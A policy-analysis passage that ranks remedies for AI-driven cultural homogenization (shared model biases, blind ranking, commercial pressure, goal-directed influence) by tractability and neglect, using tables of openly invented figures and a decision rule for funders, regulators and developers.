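A remedy is more tractable if someone has tested its effect, an identifiable party can carry it out and has a reason to, and outsiders could see whether it worked. The table applies these criteria to the main remedies. The last column gives a rough judgement of the effort directed at culture.

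| Driver | Remedy | Tested effect | Who can act | Reason to act | How to see success | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model biases | Rewarding variety in training | Yes, on two Llama models with AI judges | Developers | Weak, as users rarely notice sameness | Give people and models the same prompts | Moderate |
| Shared model biases | Local models | Better cultural knowledge, but no clear gain on values | Governments, universities | Strong for public bodies | Compare answers with local people's, and count use | Moderate |
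| Blind selection | Diversity objectives and bias corrections | Yes, on live platforms, with mixed results | Platforms | Moderate, as some versions kept users | Measure what people watch or hear over months | Low |
| Blind selection | Correcting rankers for machine preference | Only partly, in experiments | Search engines, shops | Weak | Compare the ranker's choices with people's | High |
| Commercial pressure | Safer defaults, bans and liability | Little on culture | Regulators, courts | Only if penalties exceed the gain | Inspect visible features, then measure use | High |
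| Commercial pressure | Public AI | None on what people consume | Governments, foundations | Strong while funding lasts | Compare satisfaction and time spent | Moderate |
| Goal-directed influence | Published rules and prompts | They have helped to expose crude slants | Developers, operators | Weak, or negative for an owner with an aim | Send paired requests and run the published prompt | High |
| Goal-directed influence | Dispersed ownership | Only arithmetic | Competition authorities | Market leaders will resist | Track each owner's share of use | Unclear |

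Blind selection within a single platform is the most tractable driver. It is the only one for which companies have tested remedies on millions of real users and sometimes found that the remedy also helped the business. Shared model biases are nearly as tractable, because outsiders can check a model's output without anyone's permission and a handful of developers could reach most users by changing their defaults. But the training methods for reducing these biases still need to be tested with human readers.

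Goal-directed influence is the hardest driver to treat, because the party best able to stop it is often the one exerting it, and a regulator can't penalize an aim that nobody has found. Commercial pressure is of intermediate difficulty. Companies will resist, but a regulator can overcome their resistance with a large enough penalty.

The most tractable work and the most neglected work therefore concern different parts of the same driver. Correcting one app's ranker requires only one company's consent. No single company controls the loop that runs from the ranker to musicians to the next model, so a remedy requires several companies to share data or a regulator to make them.

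### A ranking that changes with one assumption

The formula can turn such judgements into a ranking. All the numbers in the table below are invented, and "value" is in arbitrary units of good done.

| Driver | Value of solving 1% | % solved per 1% more effort | Current effort | Increase from an extra €1 million | Value of the extra €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind selection | 3 | 0.10 | €25 million | 4% | 1.20 |
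| Shared model biases | 2 | 0.10 | €20 million | 5% | 1.00 |
| Goal-directed influence | 5 | 0.03 | €20 million | 5% | 0.75 |
| Commercial pressure | 5 | 0.04 | €50 million | 2% | 0.40 |

Blind selection ranks first and commercial pressure last, although solving commercial pressure would be worth more. If a court made companies pay for the effects of their designs, and each 1% of extra enforcement then solved 0.15% of the problem instead of 0.04%, an extra million spent on commercial pressure would be worth 5 × 0.15 × 2 = 1.5, moving it from last place to first. It would overtake blind selection at anything above 0.12%, three times the original guess. Tractability estimates for problems this poorly understood could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three, so a funder should treat the original order as a starting point for argument.

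A funding threshold changes the result in another way. Suppose a decisive lawsuit costs €10 million and a partly funded one achieves nothing. A funder with only €1 million should then support work on blind selection. But if winning the lawsuit is worth 20, ten such funders would do better to pool their money for it, because €10 million spent on blind selection would be worth at most 12. *Concave and convex altruism* describes fundraising platforms that hold pledges and return them if the total falls short, which would let the ten commit without risking their money on a partly funded lawsuit.

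### The best case for each priority

The main reason to start with shared model biases is that one change to a popular model's default affects an enormous number of texts. A reason not to wait is that people may keep habits they picked up from a model even after the model has changed. The main doubt is whether readers would gain much, because the best evidence is about how varied the output is, not whether that variety improves anyone's life.

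Supporters of work on blind selection can reply that a varied model achieves little if rankers bury its more unusual output. Correcting selection early would also keep this year's errors out of next year's uploads and training data. But the gains in live tests were small, and better rankers did little for the least popular works, which are most at risk.

Commercial pressure arguably deserves priority because it determines which other remedies companies adopt. According to the European Commission, TikTok's attempt to add variety did little while the ranking system still rewarded viewing time. Changing how companies make money could therefore do more than a series of technical corrections, even if it takes longer.

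Kulveit and colleagues argue that regulatory limits on AI influence will mostly be stopgaps, because they usually require giving up something valuable, and the more they require giving up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. A country that keeps AI out of its media may also lose ground to countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues still think stopgaps could be important on the way to a more lasting solution.

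The argument applies more strongly to some remedies than to others. Companies have a strong reason to evade a ban on a very profitable feed, but almost no reason to avoid a ranker that loses no users. By the paper's reasoning, remedies that cost companies little should last longer than expensive ones. But the cheaper remedies can't keep people in charge of a culture in which machines do most of the writing and choosing.

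Kulveit and colleagues want research on strengthening human influence, including faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that advocate for people's interests, and tools for forecasting and bargaining. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep whole systems of people and machines serving human values, and admit that they lack a positive vision of what success would look like. On this view, none of the four drivers should come first, because removing one leaves the wider dependence on AI in place.

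Few people work on this; the staffing analysis lists five at the research group that led the paper. 80,000 Hours, in its profile of gradual disempowerment, finds it unclear which interventions would be best and recommends more research. Nobody can yet say what an extra million would achieve, so the case for funding this work depends mainly on the value of finding out. That justifies some research money, but it is a poor reason to delay remedies with a tested effect.

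Goal-directed influence deserves priority if the worst outcome matters most. It is the only driver in which someone looks for ways around a remedy to promote a chosen belief. A government that controlled the dominant chatbot could also use it to defend that control. The persuasive effects measured so far fade considerably within months, which makes this outcome less likely from single conversations but provides little evidence about daily use over many years.

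### How remedies help and hinder one another

Some remedies work better together. Reliable marks on AI text make it easier to correct a search engine's bias toward such text, which gives the marks a use beyond informing readers. Likewise, regulators can see from a public app without endless scrolling that users would lose little if it were banned.

Other combinations do harm. Training a model to imitate many communities faithfully helps both people who want to write in their own voice and propagandists who want to sound like neighbours. Personalization can preserve differences between writers, but it needs a profile of each writer, which is valuable to advertisers. Strict rules with high fixed compliance costs may reduce the pressure on developers to hold users' attention, but drive out small developers. That would leave fewer independent models, more shared biases and more power for each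 remaining owner.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a problem in which using one institution to correct another shifts the burden onto the first. If AI replaces much of people's paid work and the state supports them from taxes on AI, people keep an income, but the state no longer depends on their taxes, so they have less influence over it. Public AI could have a similar effect on culture. If one government chatbot replaced several commercial ones, ministers would gain influence as advertisers lost it. Funding several independent providers would reduce that risk, though they would duplicate some work.

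Easy remedies may also make later systemic change harder, a possibility Broi raises. For example, a platform that adds a "more variety" button could tell lawmakers that they don't need to regulate its default feed, even if hardly anyone presses the button. Regulators can guard against this by asking how many people's feeds changed and by how much.

The order of remedies also matters. Measurement has to come before most other remedies, because once a system is everywhere, nobody can record what people would have written or heard without it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much widely consumed content people create, how common close relationships with AI are, and how cultural transmission changes. Tests of a label's accuracy should come before any ranking penalty based on it, or the penalty will fall on wrongly flagged musicians. Where a company profits from the drift, its incentives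 have to change before the ranker does, or at the same time. Otherwise the company has reason to reverse the change to the ranker in its next round of tests.

The exception is a language that is losing its last fluent speakers, which can't wait for measurements.

### A decision rule

Anyone choosing a remedy should first use the substitution tests to find out which driver is at work. The best remedy then depends on what they control.

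If the baseline is missing, a funder should pay for that first. Otherwise, it should pay for a remedy that has a tested effect and a party willing to carry it out, but that no company would fund alone. Studies of machine preference and of the loop between rankers, creators and new models qualify if someone can get the data. If a project needs a minimum sum, the funder should promise its share on condition that others supply the rest. It should also recalculate the ranking with each option's tractability tripled and then cut to a third, and split the money if the order changes.

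If a company earns more because of the drift, the regulator should change the default for a visible feature or raise the expected penalty above the gain. If it doesn't, access to data and a deadline for an independent test are probably enough, and the company can choose the technical solution. If the influence serves the government's own aim, the decision should go to a court or another body that ministers don't control.

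Before releasing a model, a developer should give the same prompts to the new model, its predecessor and a group of people. If the new model's answers are much less varied than people's, the developer should try a better default prompt, then retrain if the number of distinct ideas doesn't rise. If the answers are varied but users still see the same few things, the developer should work on the ranker first. If the company's own instructions cause the narrowing, the developer should publish or remove them.
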